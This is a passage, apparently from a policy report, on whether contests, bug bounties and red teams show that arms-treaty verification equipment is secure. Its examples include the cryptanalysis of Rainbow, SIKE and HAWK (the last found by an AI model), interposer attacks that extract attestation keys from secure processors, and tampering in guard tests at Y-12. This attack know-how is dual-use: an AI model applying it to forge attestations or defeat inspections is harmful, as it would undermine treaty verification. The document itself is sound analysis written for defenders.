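Test ban rehearsals are rare because each one needs a large site, a camp and a couple of hundred people. A cryptographic design is a few pages of mathematics, so anybody can copy it and spend years attacking it at home. Verification systems depend on such designs. A camera in the host's building can attach a digital signature to each picture. The signature is a number that only the camera's secret key can produce and that anyone can check with a matching public key. Attestation also relies on signatures, so a host that could forge them could pass off fake pictures and reports to the inspector as genuine.

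The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy has a full description of it, because the enemy will eventually get one. A treaty host will certainly have a full description of the verification technology, so publishing the design gives away little, and it lets people with no stake in the design's success look for flaws.

### How a competition works

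The contest that produced the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) became the model for later ones. In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for a cipher to replace one from the 1970s. It published its criteria in advance. Resistance to attack came first, followed by speed and memory use on devices from smart cards to servers, and the cipher had to be free of royalties. Fifteen designs qualified in 1998. The competing designers had good reason to attack one another's ciphers, and many of the attacks came from them. At the first conference, cryptographers found a weakness in Deutsche Telekom's entry, MAGENTA, during the session where its designers presented it. NIST named five finalists in 1999 and in 2000 chose Rijndael, designed by two Belgians.

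Analysts in such a contest also publish attacks that only partly work. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and the attacks that are much faster than trying every key work only on versions with seven rounds or fewer. Schneier objects to prize contests because nobody knows how hard the entrants tried. That objection is weaker when analysts publish their failed and partial attempts.

NIST opened its post-quantum competition in December 2016 to find replacements for RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two families that protect most internet connections. A large enough quantum computer could break both. The competition covered signatures and key agreement, the step in which two computers settle on a shared secret key.

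| Date | Stage | Designs |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | First round | 69 |
| January 2019 | Second round | 26 |
| July 2020 | Third round | 15 (7 finalists and 8 alternates) |
| July 2022 | First selections | 4 chosen, 4 more kept for further study |
| August 2024 | First standards | 3 |
| March 2025 | Further selection | 1 |

The three standards are ML-KEM for key agreement, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. NIST renamed its fourth choice, Falcon, to FN-DSA. In 2025 it added HQC, a backup for ML-KEM that uses different mathematics.

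NIST dropped some entries because they were slow, bulky or too similar to a better rival, but it dropped many others because of attacks. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023), the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, who had helped design several entries, counted nearly half of the original 69 as broken. The late losses are more worrying than the early ones. By July 2020, experts had studied the remaining 15 designs for more than two years, yet attacks eliminated three of them over the next two years: GeMSS, Rainbow and SIKE.

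### Rainbow

Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt published the Rainbow signature scheme in 2005, and by 2020 it was one of three signature finalists. A Rainbow public key is a list of quadratic equations. To sign a message, the owner finds values that solve the equations, and anyone can check the signature by substituting those values. Solving a large random system of quadratic equations is extremely hard, but the owner knows a hidden layered structure in these equations that turns the problem into easy linear algebra.

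Ward Beullens, then at KU Leuven in Belgium, first rewrote the description of the Rainbow scheme in simpler terms, partly hoping that more people would attack it. The rewriting helped Beullens find two attacks that weakened the scheme. In February 2022, after moving to IBM in Zurich, Beullens presented a third attack in a paper called *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*.

The smallest version in the second-round submission had 64 equations in 96 unknowns. Beullens's method first picks a random list of values and computes 64 linear equations from it and the public key. Because of the hidden layers, roughly one pick in 16 produces linear equations that part of the secret key satisfies. Those equations eliminate 64 of the unknowns, leaving 64 quadratic equations in only 32 unknowns, which are much easier to solve. The rest of the key follows quickly. On average, the attack took 53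 hours on a laptop.

Larger versions of Rainbow were still impractical to break, but they no longer met NIST's security targets, and NIST dropped the scheme that July. The weakness came from the layers, which the designers had added to make an older scheme, Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar (UOV), more efficient. UOV, which has no such layers, is a candidate in NIST's current signature contest, as are its relatives MAYO and SNOVA. Heiser (2025) pointed to a newer attack on UOV that also significantly affects MAYO and SNOVA, in *Thoughts about Cloudflare's "State of the post-quantum internet in 2025"*.

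### SIKE

SIKE was a key agreement scheme with unusually small keys, based on a design that David Jao and Luca De Feo published in 2011. The design uses elliptic curves and isogenies, which are maps from one curve to another. The secret is a long path of small isogenies from a public starting curve to a public end curve. In the smallest version, one user's path has 137 steps with about three choices at each, which gives about 10⁶⁵ possible paths.

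Each user also had to publish where their secret path sends certain points on the starting curve, so that both could arrive at the same key. Specialists knew that this extra information might be dangerous. Christophe Petit had shown in 2017 that it could be used to break some unbalanced variants, but nobody knew how to use it against SIKE itself. In July 2022 NIST kept SIKE for a fourth round of study.

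Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke it before the month was over, using a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997 in work unrelated to cryptography. The theorem concerns maps between surfaces, some of which can be made by combining two elliptic curves. An attacker guesses a small piece of the secret path and uses the published points to build a map from a surface made this way. If the guess is right, the map leads to another surface made of two curves, which almost never happens with a wrong guess.

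The attacker can therefore check the path piece by piece. Checking each of the 137 steps separately, with three choices per step, would take at most 411 tests instead of 10⁶⁵. Castryck and Decru's first program recovered a key for the smallest version in about an hour on one processor core, and a later one took about ten minutes. The time grows only modestly with key size, so a slightly larger key would not have helped. Microsoft had offered $50,000 for breaking a reduced version, which now took six minutes to break.

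Reviewers had missed this attack for eleven years because it relied on a theorem from a part of mathematics that few of them knew. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, but they combined it with an ordinary elliptic-curve scheme, so an attacker would have had to break both.

### A protocol that failed while its cipher held

Rainbow and SIKE failed because their mathematics was weaker than it looked. A protocol, the sequence of messages in which people use a cipher, can fail even if nobody breaks the cipher.

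Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol in 1978 that lets two computer users confirm each other's identity. Alice sends Bob her name and a random number, encrypted so that only Bob can read them. Bob sends back Alice's number and one of his own, encrypted for Alice. Alice returns Bob's number, encrypted for Bob. By returning each other's numbers, Alice and Bob show that they could read the messages encrypted for them.

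In 1995 Gavin Lowe found that a third user, Charlie, could impersonate Alice to Bob. Alice begins an ordinary conversation with Charlie, who decrypts her first message, encrypts it again for Bob and sends it on. Bob thinks the message is from Alice and replies to her. Charlie can't read the reply, but he passes it to Alice, who assumes that it came from him. She decrypts it and returns the number inside, encrypted for Charlie. Charlie forwards that number to Bob, which convinces Bob that he is talking to Alice. The attack fails if Bob simply includes his own name in his reply, because Alice can then see that it did not come from Charlie.

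The flaw lasted 17 years in a three-message protocol, largely because people had been worrying about outsiders, and Charlie is a legitimate user. Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham had analysed the protocol formally in the late 1980s, but their method assumed that the participants were honest.

That assumption would not hold in a treaty, where the host is both a participant and the suspected cheater. Suppose an inspector sends a random number to a detector, which signs the number to show that it is genuine. If the reply does not show where the detector is, the host could pass the number to a genuine detector in another building and bring back a valid signature without breaking any cipher.

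### What a proof adds and assumes

After finding the attack, Lowe used a program to search every possible sequence of messages among a few users and an intruder. The program found the flaw in the old protocol and no flaw in the repaired one. Lowe then proved that if an attack on the repaired version existed with any number of users, one would also exist in the small system. Together, the search and the proof rule out every attack that can be described in the model, including those nobody has thought of. Failed attempts to break the protocol could not rule out all of these attacks, however many attempts were made.

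A proof covers only what its model includes. Lowe, for example, assumed that encryption could not be broken. Researchers had also proved important properties of the handshake that secures Wi-Fi, but in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens tricked devices into reinstalling an old key. Their attack did not contradict the proof, because the model did not cover when a device should install a key. Proofs about a design also don't cover flaws in the chip that runs it.

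Security proofs for ciphers and signatures usually show that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. If the problem turns out to be easy, the proof is still correct but gives no assurance that the scheme is secure. Designers can also make mistakes in how they use the problem. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to attack published constructions and found eight that failed at their stated settings or claims. All eight failures came from the way the designers had used the hard problem.

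One of the eight was a commitment scheme, the digital version of a sealed envelope, but a flaw let the sender open it to show any message. A host might use a commitment scheme to lock in a declaration before an inspection. With this one, the host could wait to see what the inspectors found and then reveal a declaration that matched.

Checking proofs is a growing problem. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes conference papers with 50-page proof appendices that the reviewers did not have to read. Proof-checking software such as Lean can confirm each step, and Saarinen expects some conferences to require it, but it does not check whether the statement being proved is the right one.

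### HAWK and the arrival of AI

NIST began a second contest in 2022 to get a wider range of signature schemes. It started with 40 designs in 2023 and cut them to 14 in 2024. In May 2026 it chose nine for a third round, which it expected to take about two years, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*. HAWK, one of the nine, lasted eleven weeks in that round.

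HAWK's security depends on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In June 2026, four academics published an attack that would have broken HAWK completely if four plausible assumptions about number theory were true, but one assumption was false. When Saarinen tried to implement the attack over two days with AI help, it succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts on a toy version in dimension 8 and in none of 51 attempts in dimension 16.

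An AI model found the attack that did work. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would permit an attack, but had not worked out whether anyone could find one. The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Its human supervisor was not a lattice specialist and mostly gave project management advice. Two copies of the model worked on the key idea, but one gave up on it too early and only the other pursued it to the end.

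The estimated number of operations needed to break HAWK-256, the smallest version, fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that recovering a key took 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. HAWK-256 was only a practice target, and the larger versions remained impractical to break. But they would have needed keys twice as long to regain their intended strength, which would have removed most of HAWK's appeal. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published the result.

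The contest worked in the sense that the attack was found before anyone was using HAWK, so no deployed system had to change. But HAWK had already passed two rounds of expert review, and Saarinen thought its designers knew most of the ingredients of the attack well. Cong Ling, one of the four academics behind the failed attack, said on NIST's forum that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis."

The same model improved an attack on seven-round AES by a factor of 200 to 800. This does not change AES in practice either, because the attack needs the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice and the real cipher has three more rounds. The result did show how the work is shifting from finding attacks to checking them. The model produced the attack in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was right. The HAWK attack was easier to trust because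 anybody could run it and see whether it recovered a key.

### Factoring records and asymptotic results

An attacker breaks an RSA key by finding the two prime numbers whose product is part of the public key. The company RSA published a series of such products as challenges in 1991, and the record for factoring one had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the record was broken twice in September 2026. Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the help of an AI coding agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored an 896-bit one. The agents adapted existing free software to graphics processors and ran it on machines that would otherwise have been idle, but did not invent a new method.

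By the usual formula for the running time of the best published method, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896. As Weis pointed out, that is within reach of many organisations with large data centres. Old equipment that still uses 1,024-bit keys needs replacing. A 2,048-bit number, the common size today, takes about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896, so the records alone do not threaten it.

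In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the number of steps needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Many theoretical results had assumed the hypothesis. Deployed cryptography does not depend on it directly, and a subexponential number of steps can still be enormous. For example, 2^(n/log₂ n) is subexponential, but is about 2¹⁰⁰ when n = 1,000. The refutation has nevertheless had some effect on cryptanalysis. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026) mentions slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation.

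The group, made up of outside cryptographers, was mainly assessing a different result, a quantum algorithm that Anthropic published in November 2026. The algorithm targets problems on structured lattices, the kind that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use, and becomes far faster than earlier attacks as the lattice's degree grows. But Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, points out that the standards use fixed degrees of at most 1,024, much too small for the advantage to appear. The group estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest version of ML-KEM.

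The standards are therefore no easier to break today, but there is more reason to worry about their long-term security because cryptographers expect to improve the algorithm. The review group advises organisations to keep moving to the new standards, use the highest security level that is practical for them, and combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. That last precaution would have protected the users in the SIKE trial.

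### How long is long enough?

| Design | Year of publication | Year of the attack | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needham–Schroeder protocol | 1978 | 1995 | 17 |
| Rainbow | 2005 | 2022 | 17 |
| SIKE's underlying scheme | 2011 | 2022 | 11 |
| HAWK | 2022 | 2026 | under 4 |

If designs had to survive ten years before anyone relied on them, the first three in the table would still have been accepted. A twenty-year rule would have excluded all four, but it would also have kept ML-KEM out of use until long after many governments expect to need it. The table also lists only failures, so it omits RSA, which has lasted nearly fifty years in public, with larger keys as computers improved.

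Years are a poor measure of scrutiny, as the cash machine processors showed. Rainbow got more useful scrutiny in its last few years, when it was a finalist and Beullens was working on it, than in the previous dozen. AI makes years an even worse measure. If 60 hours of searching can find what two rounds of review missed, ten years without a known attack before 2026 are weaker evidence of security than they seemed. But a design that survives a serious AI search has passed a harder test. Anthropic reported no improvement in non-quantum attacks on mainstream lattice schemes, and the review group considers the absence of better attacks on the unstructured ones meaningful evidence for their security. The group wants AI companies to publish what they tried, which designs resisted and how much effort they made, because a report of finding no attack needs those details to be useful.

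AI models may be particularly good at catching failures like SIKE's, because their training covers both cryptography and the mathematics that cryptographers neglect. They can also test obscure industrial ciphers, which ambitious academics tend to avoid because breaking one does far less for a career than breaking a NIST finalist and may not even earn a publication. Anthropic's model found a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, an internationally standardized cipher for low-power devices. The attack needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and takes under an hour on a desktop computer, whereas the best previous attack on 13 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. The full cipher remains unbroken, but its safety margin is much smaller than published research had suggested.

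Challenges that nobody wins can mislead in the same way. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi offered prizes in 2023 and 2024 for breaking reduced versions of McEliece, an encryption scheme from 1978. When the contest closed in May 2024, the hardest puzzle anyone had solved was at level 83 on the organisers' scale. Two years later Saarinen, working with AI, solved one at level 252 in about six minutes on a laptop. The full-strength scheme uses different settings, and Saarinen found no convincing evidence that the new attacks break it.

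A protocol written for one treaty would be among the least glamorous targets for cryptanalysts. Negotiators can avoid much of the problem by using standard algorithms and inventing as little as possible. Some parts have to be new, such as the messages between a detector and an inspector. An AI search for weaknesses in those parts, at $100,000, would be a small item in a verification budget, and the host could afford one too.

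### Attackers who keep results secret

The public record includes only what people choose to publish. IBM's designers of the cipher that AES replaced knew about differential cryptanalysis in 1974. They strengthened the cipher against it and, at the request of the US National Security Agency (NSA), kept the technique secret. Other designers worked for about 16 years without knowing about one of the best ways to break their ciphers, until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it and published it around 1990.

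A public contest gives weaker evidence that a design is sound if analysts keep some of the flaws they find secret. In the earlier calculation, with a 50 per cent chance of a flaw and a 60 per cent chance of finding it, a clean report left a 29 per cent chance of a flaw. If analysts who find a flaw publish it only half the time, that chance rises to 41 per cent when no flaw is published, including about an 18 per cent chance that somebody already knows the flaw and is keeping quiet.

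In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and are withholding their methods. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, quotes Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as confirming that the discovery is new and valid but poses no immediate threat.

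Nobody has said publicly which algorithms are affected. The NSA's guidance tells operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, but it does not describe any algorithm as broken, and it allows 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, received a briefing and gave this advice: "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). If he is right, the reassuring figure for 2,048-bit RSA applies only to published methods. The companies say that NIST's post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses.

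Two companies found these weaknesses within months of each other, so they are probably not the only ones that could. They note that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. A state that found the weaknesses first would have little reason to announce it, particularly if it was hosting inspections under a treaty that relied on the affected algorithms.

Website owners can update their software, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. Treaty instruments are harder to change. The inspector has authenticated a specific detector and its software and sealed them in the host's building, perhaps for decades. Replacing the signature scheme means opening the seal and repeating the authentication, and allowing remote updates would give the host another way to tamper with the instrument. Designers could reduce the risk by having the instrument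 sign everything from the start with two schemes based on unrelated mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both.

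## Bug bounties and hacking contests against secure hardware

Even an unbroken signature scheme gives no protection if the host can extract the secret key from the chip that holds it. Attacking a chip takes different skills from attacking a published design, and few verification agencies employ people who have them. Companies and governments often reach such people through a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay anyone who finds a security flaw and reports it privately.

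The owner first publishes rules that list the eligible targets, the permitted methods and the rewards, which are usually larger for more serious flaws. Hunters who follow the rules get "safe harbour", a promise that the owner will not take legal action against them. A hunter who finds a flaw sends the owner a description and a demonstration. The owner checks the report, pays the hunter and prepares a repair, and the hunter normally does not disclose the flaw publicly until the repair is ready.

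The security company Sophos runs a bounty on its own products. Its *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* explains that outsiders test the products all year round, in configurations the company cannot fully reproduce. But some hunters prefer easy, usually minor flaws that they can report in large numbers. Payment by results encourages this, because a hunter who spends three months on a difficult idea that fails earns nothing, while a salaried red team would still be paid.

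### DARPA's bounty on experimental processors

In 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran its first bug bounty, on processors from a programme that tried to block whole classes of attack in hardware, so that even badly written software would be safe to run. DARPA (2020) lists four design teams: Lockheed Martin, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the University of Michigan, and the University of Cambridge with the research institute SRI International. Synack, a company with a network of vetted freelance hackers, supplied the attackers. It also held an open qualifying contest, for which more than 500 people registered and 24 qualified.

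DARPA's *FETT BUG BOUNTY* invited hackers to attack software running on secure processors. The hackers connected over the internet to reprogrammable circuits in Amazon's cloud that imitated the processors, so nobody attacked a finished chip. The design teams had deliberately installed programs, such as a medical records database, with known weaknesses that an attacker could have exploited on an ordinary processor. Hackers could also write their own flawed programs to try to get past the hardware's defences.

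According to DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021), more than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours on the processors between July and October and found ten flaws, seven critical and three of high severity. The design teams fixed four before the event ended. DARPA concluded that the bounty had "successfully proved the value" of the designs.

The sources of the flaws are the best evidence for that conclusion. Most of the reports did not involve the weak programs that the design teams had installed, so the hardware largely did what its designers intended. Most of the critical flaws arose at the interfaces between the hardware, its built-in software and the operating system. IEEE Spectrum's *Darpa Hacks Its Secure Hardware, Fends Off Most Attacks* gives the example of a hacker who took a password manager out of a protected area by attacking the software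 that guarded it.

The count of ten is weaker evidence of how many flaws remain. In Synack's *How I hacked my way to the top*, a newcomer who joined through the qualifying contest describes finding four flaws in MIT's design and two in the Cambridge one. If DARPA counted them the same way, this one person found six of the ten. Without that person, DARPA might have reported four flaws from almost the same number of researchers and hours. The average researcher also spent only about 22 hours on the task.

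No attacks on Michigan's processor, Morpheus, succeeded. It encrypts the addresses a program uses to find its code and data, and changes the encryption about 20 times a second, so anything an attacker learns is soon out of date. University of Michigan's *U-M computer chip wins against 500+ hackers* (2021) declared that the "unhackable" chip had lived up to its name, but the chip's designer, Todd Austin, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Morpheus Turns a CPU Into a Rubik's Cube to Defeat Hackers*, "I think it is hackable. But it's super hard to hack."

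Austin's caution is sensible, because a clean result for one processor out of five could easily be luck. If ten flaws fell at random among five equally secure processors, there would be a 48 per cent chance that at least one had none. The published results also don't show how many of the 13,000 hours went to Morpheus. Austin's team wanted the chip to be so hard to understand that attackers would give up. Hunters who are paid by the flaw have good reason to switch to an easier target, which a state that needed to break this particular chip could not do.

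### A contest with planted flaws

DARPA could not work out what share of the flaws the hunters had found. The organisers of Hack@DAC, a contest that began in 2018, can do so because they plant flaws in a chip design. Entrants get the full design and look for the flaws at the stage before manufacture. The planted flaws resemble the mistakes of honest engineers rather than the trojans that a dishonest factory might add later.

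*When a Patch is Not Enough* (2018) reports the results of the first contest, which 54 teams entered. The final lasted eight hours and used an open-source chip design called PULPissimo, into which the organisers had put 21 flaws, many of them modelled on real ones. The teams found ten of these, or 48 per cent, though the share is approximate because the paper's text and results table disagree about a few flaws. They also found nine flaws that the organisers had not planted. If the teams were equally good at finding both kinds, the original design had about 19 flaws of its own, and the teams missed about ten of them.

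The organisers then tried to find the same flaws with industry-standard software that checks a design against written security rules. The software detected nine of the 21 planted flaws, even though the people writing the rules already knew where the flaws were. Only three of the nine were among the ten the teams had found.

| Planted flaws | Number |
|---|---|
| Found by both the teams and the software | 3 |
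| Found only by the teams | 7 |
| Found only by the software | 6 |
| Missed by both | 5 |

These results allow a rare check on estimating undiscovered flaws from the overlap between two searches. The formula gives a total of 30 (10 × 9 ÷ 3), but the true number was 21. The estimate was too high because people and software tended to find different flaws. With an overlap of only three, chance could also have changed the estimate considerably.

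The teams concentrated on the circuit design and ignored the software that would run on it, so nobody noticed that a secret key would end up in unprotected memory. The password checker contained several flaws, and the more obvious ones helped to hide another. A host designing a hidden switch could use the same trick by leaving a minor flaw nearby for inspectors to find.

Later contests used OpenTitan, an open-source design for a chip that stores keys and checks that a computer has started up with the right software. In *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions*, Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) describe combining simulation, formal checking, automatic code review, random testing and a language model. They found flaws such as a key that ordinary software could read and secrets that remained in the chip after a command to erase them. They don't report what share of the planted flaws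 they found, so it is unclear whether combining methods worked much better than what the 2018 teams did.

### Secure processors in data centres

Data centres already use commercial processors with protections of this kind. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor where a program can run without the computer's owner reading or changing it. The processor encrypts the program's data before sending it to the memory chips. It can also produce an attestation, signed with a key the owner should never be able to obtain. Many proposals for verifying AI agreements rely on attestation because it could let an inspector check remotely what a host's machines were running.

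Intel sells two such systems, SGX and TDX, and AMD sells one, SEV-SNP. NVIDIA offers similar protection, called Confidential Computing, on its AI processors. In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on these systems. All three used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket.

| Attack | What the researchers compromised | Server memory | Equipment cost |
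|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Protected memory on Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | About $50 |
| WireTap | The attestation key of Intel SGX | DDR4 | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Attestation keys for Intel SGX and TDX, a program's signing key on AMD SEV-SNP, and through them NVIDIA's attestation | DDR5, the newer type | Under $1,000 |

Researchers at KU Leuven and in Birmingham built Battering RAM, an attack that KU Leuven says needs only limited physical access to a server's motherboard. Intel and AMD had responded to an earlier attack from the same group with software fixes, but Battering RAM showed that the hardware was still vulnerable. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that WireTap's researchers extracted a machine's key within 45 minutes.

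WireTap and TEE.fail exploit a trade-off in the memory encryption. To protect much larger memories than before, the manufacturers chose a method that always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same value. Someone watching the memory traffic can therefore recognise repeated values and gradually work out a secret without breaking the cipher.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted a key from an Intel machine whose attestation status was fully trusted and up to date, which let them sign false statements that any checker would accept. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran AI programs without protection while the checks still passed. Using another computer's attestation is the same kind of deception as relaying an inspector's question to a genuine detector in another building. A host could use it to run a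 forbidden job on one machine while presenting a second machine's attestation.

An earlier estimate had put the cost of equipment for such attacks at about $170,000, and some companies that relied on these processors argued that the attacks were practical only in a well-equipped laboratory. Chuang and colleagues spent less by buying second-hand parts. The lower price makes little difference to a state, which could always have afforded $170,000, but it helps the defence because many more universities can now afford to look for such flaws.

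### When the suspect owns the building

Intel replied that the attacks were outside the protection it had promised. It cited a 2021 paper in which it had said that this type of memory encryption gives only limited protection against someone with physical access (Intel 2025). It did not plan to list the attacks in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, and it advised users to check how well the machines they trust are physically protected. Intel kept this position after TEE.fail (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025). Chuang and colleagues report that AMD also considers such attacks out of scope. An optional setting on newer Intel processors gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but Intel told the researchers that no update could change the memory encryption in its current processors.

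This is a reasonable position for most customers. A bank that rents a server from a large cloud company worries mainly about hackers and other customers, and the cloud company has guards and locked doors. Under a treaty, the guards work for the host, which is the party suspected of cheating. The host can open the server, control its operating system and take as long as it likes, so the manufacturers' threat model leaves out the attacker the inspector has to worry about.

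Some users of these processors are responding by checking that a machine is in a trusted data centre, or by accepting attestations only from a list of approved processors. A list would also help an inspector, because the host could no longer sign with a key taken from a chip bought elsewhere. But the host also has the approved processors, and could forge attestations from any one of them by extracting its key. Checking the location doesn't help when the approved location is the host's own building.

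The inspector therefore has to protect the server physically, with a sealed enclosure and cameras. This protection again depends on seals, which Johnston's team defeated in four minutes on average. The host could also extract the key before the inspector seals the server, then remove the interposer, pass the inspection and keep forging statements for years. To prevent this, inspectors would need to follow the processors from the factory to the enclosure, or require chips that can create new keys after sealing.

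### What a flaw is worth

The hunters in DARPA's bounty needed about 1,300 hours to find each flaw. At $250 an hour, twice the rate that Schneier assumed for a good analyst in 1998, their labor would cost $325,000 a flaw. The University of Michigan says the rewards on offer were "tens of thousands of dollars". Even if DARPA had paid out $100,000 in total, the hunters would have earned less than $8 an hour on average. Many presumably took part for the challenge or the reputation, and the newcomer who did so well describes the work as satisfying and meaningful.

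A hunter can sometimes earn more by selling a flaw to a broker, who supplies it to clients that want to use it, than by claiming a bounty. Austin told IEEE Spectrum that every item priced at $200,000 or more on the list of one broker, Zerodium, was a way to run code remotely on someone else's machine. Those prices reflect what spies and police forces need. A treaty host doesn't need to break in remotely, so a method that requires opening the server might fetch little from a broker and still be extremely valuable to the host.

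A state could also do the work itself. At $250 an hour, repeating DARPA's 13,000 hours would cost $3.25 million, roughly what Britain spends on warhead verification research in a year. A host that wanted to hide weapons or a large AI project worth billions could easily afford that. A bounty is unlikely to match what the flaw is worth to such a host.

The sponsor of a bounty doesn't have to outbid the host every time, however. If five hunters find the same flaw independently, the host has to buy the silence of all five, including those it has never heard of, while the sponsor needs only one to come forward. A large reward is therefore most useful for flaws that many people could find, and much less useful for those that only a few specialists could find, particularly if most of those specialists already work for the host.

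Scope rules can weaken a bounty as much as low payouts can. Bounty hunters have little reason to spend months on physical attacks that the manufacturer has declared out of scope. University researchers carried out the 2025 attacks, and for them publication is a reward in itself. A bounty for treaty equipment would have to explicitly pay for physical attacks and supply real devices, since a remote copy in the cloud would prevent hunters from trying most of what a host could do.

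### AI agents as flaw-finders

These prices are based on the assumption that people do the searching, which became a poor assumption in 2026. An AI model found the attack on HAWK, and bounty hunters have begun to use AI agents on ordinary software. *The bug bounty market is bifurcating*, by a bounty hunter who writes as at1as, describes a system of nine agents whose findings earned seven entries in the CVE catalogue. This is one person's account, and most of the affected programs were still confidential when it appeared. The essay also describes a market under pressure from both worthless machine-written reports and models that find flaws faster than volunteers can repair them.

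Language models can also help find flaws in chip designs. Paria and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have long since surpassed, to search OpenTitan one module at a time. It flagged a disabled defence in the encryption unit and a path by which a secret key could leak. The team confirmed such suggestions with ordinary engineering tools, because the model's tests could look correct and still check the wrong thing. The model also wrote working demonstrations of flaws the team had already found and described to it.

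Faster searching helps both sides, but not equally. Suppose AI gives Brian and Paddy, the defender and the attacker in Anderson's example, ten times as many hours each. Brian now finds almost 10 per cent of the bugs instead of 1 per cent. But Paddy finds about ten bugs instead of one, and the chance that Brian has already found all ten is less than one in a billion. For the simple detector with ten bugs, the extra hours favour Brian, because he is practically certain to find every bug before Paddy finds any.

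A modern server processor is much closer to the first case than the second. Its manufacturer also can't repair the circuits after they are made, though software can work around some flaws. Governments that want to benefit from cheap AI searches should therefore run them on the design before production, and keep the part that signs the inspector's statements as small as possible.

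## Who runs the red team and what it stands to gain

People who search a design for flaws usually have an interest in the result. The laboratory that built a detector wants it to pass, while a state that hopes to cheat may be glad to find a weakness and keep it secret. If a team would hide every flaw it found, a clean report from that team is not evidence that the design is secure.

| Possible tester | What it gains by reporting a flaw | What it gains from a clean report |
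|---|---|---|
| The builder | A better product, after delay and expense | A finished project and perhaps more orders |
| A paid contractor | A reputation for skill, and perhaps the job of repairing the flaw | A contented client who may hire it again |
| The sponsoring government | Time to repair the flaw before relying on the equipment | Support for a policy it has already announced |
| A rival state | A safer treaty and some credit for honesty | Continued use of any flaw it has kept secret |
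| An international body | A warning before its members rely on the equipment | Confidence in its own work |
| Academics | A publication | Usually very little |

Robbins and colleagues advise sponsors to ask a red team whether it has a conflict of interest and how it knows. They also suggest asking whether the team can repair the problems it finds. Using one company for both jobs would be convenient, but a company that sells repairs has a reason to make the problems sound serious.

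### Guards who saw the attack plans

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee makes parts for American nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. On 26 June 2003, its guards defeated all four mock attacks in a test. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two of them, so the site manager became suspicious and eventually called in the inspector general of the Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the site.

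The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two of the participating guards had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before the test. Both denied that this had affected what they did. The investigators concluded that the results were tainted and unreliable.

They also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, several of whom described similar conduct going back to the mid-1980s. According to these witnesses, managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would choose, and whether to expect a diversion. Guards had parked trucks in places where they could use them for cover. Some had disabled the laser equipment that registers simulated shots, by removing the batteries or smearing the sensors with mud or Vaseline, so that no attacker could "kill" them.

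The investigators found this testimony credible but had no documents to support it. Two employees the witnesses had named denied passing on secrets. They said training focused on the site's weakest points, which the tests also targeted, so guards might have mistaken ordinary preparation for a leak. This could explain some of the stories, but not the viewing of the simulations in 2003.

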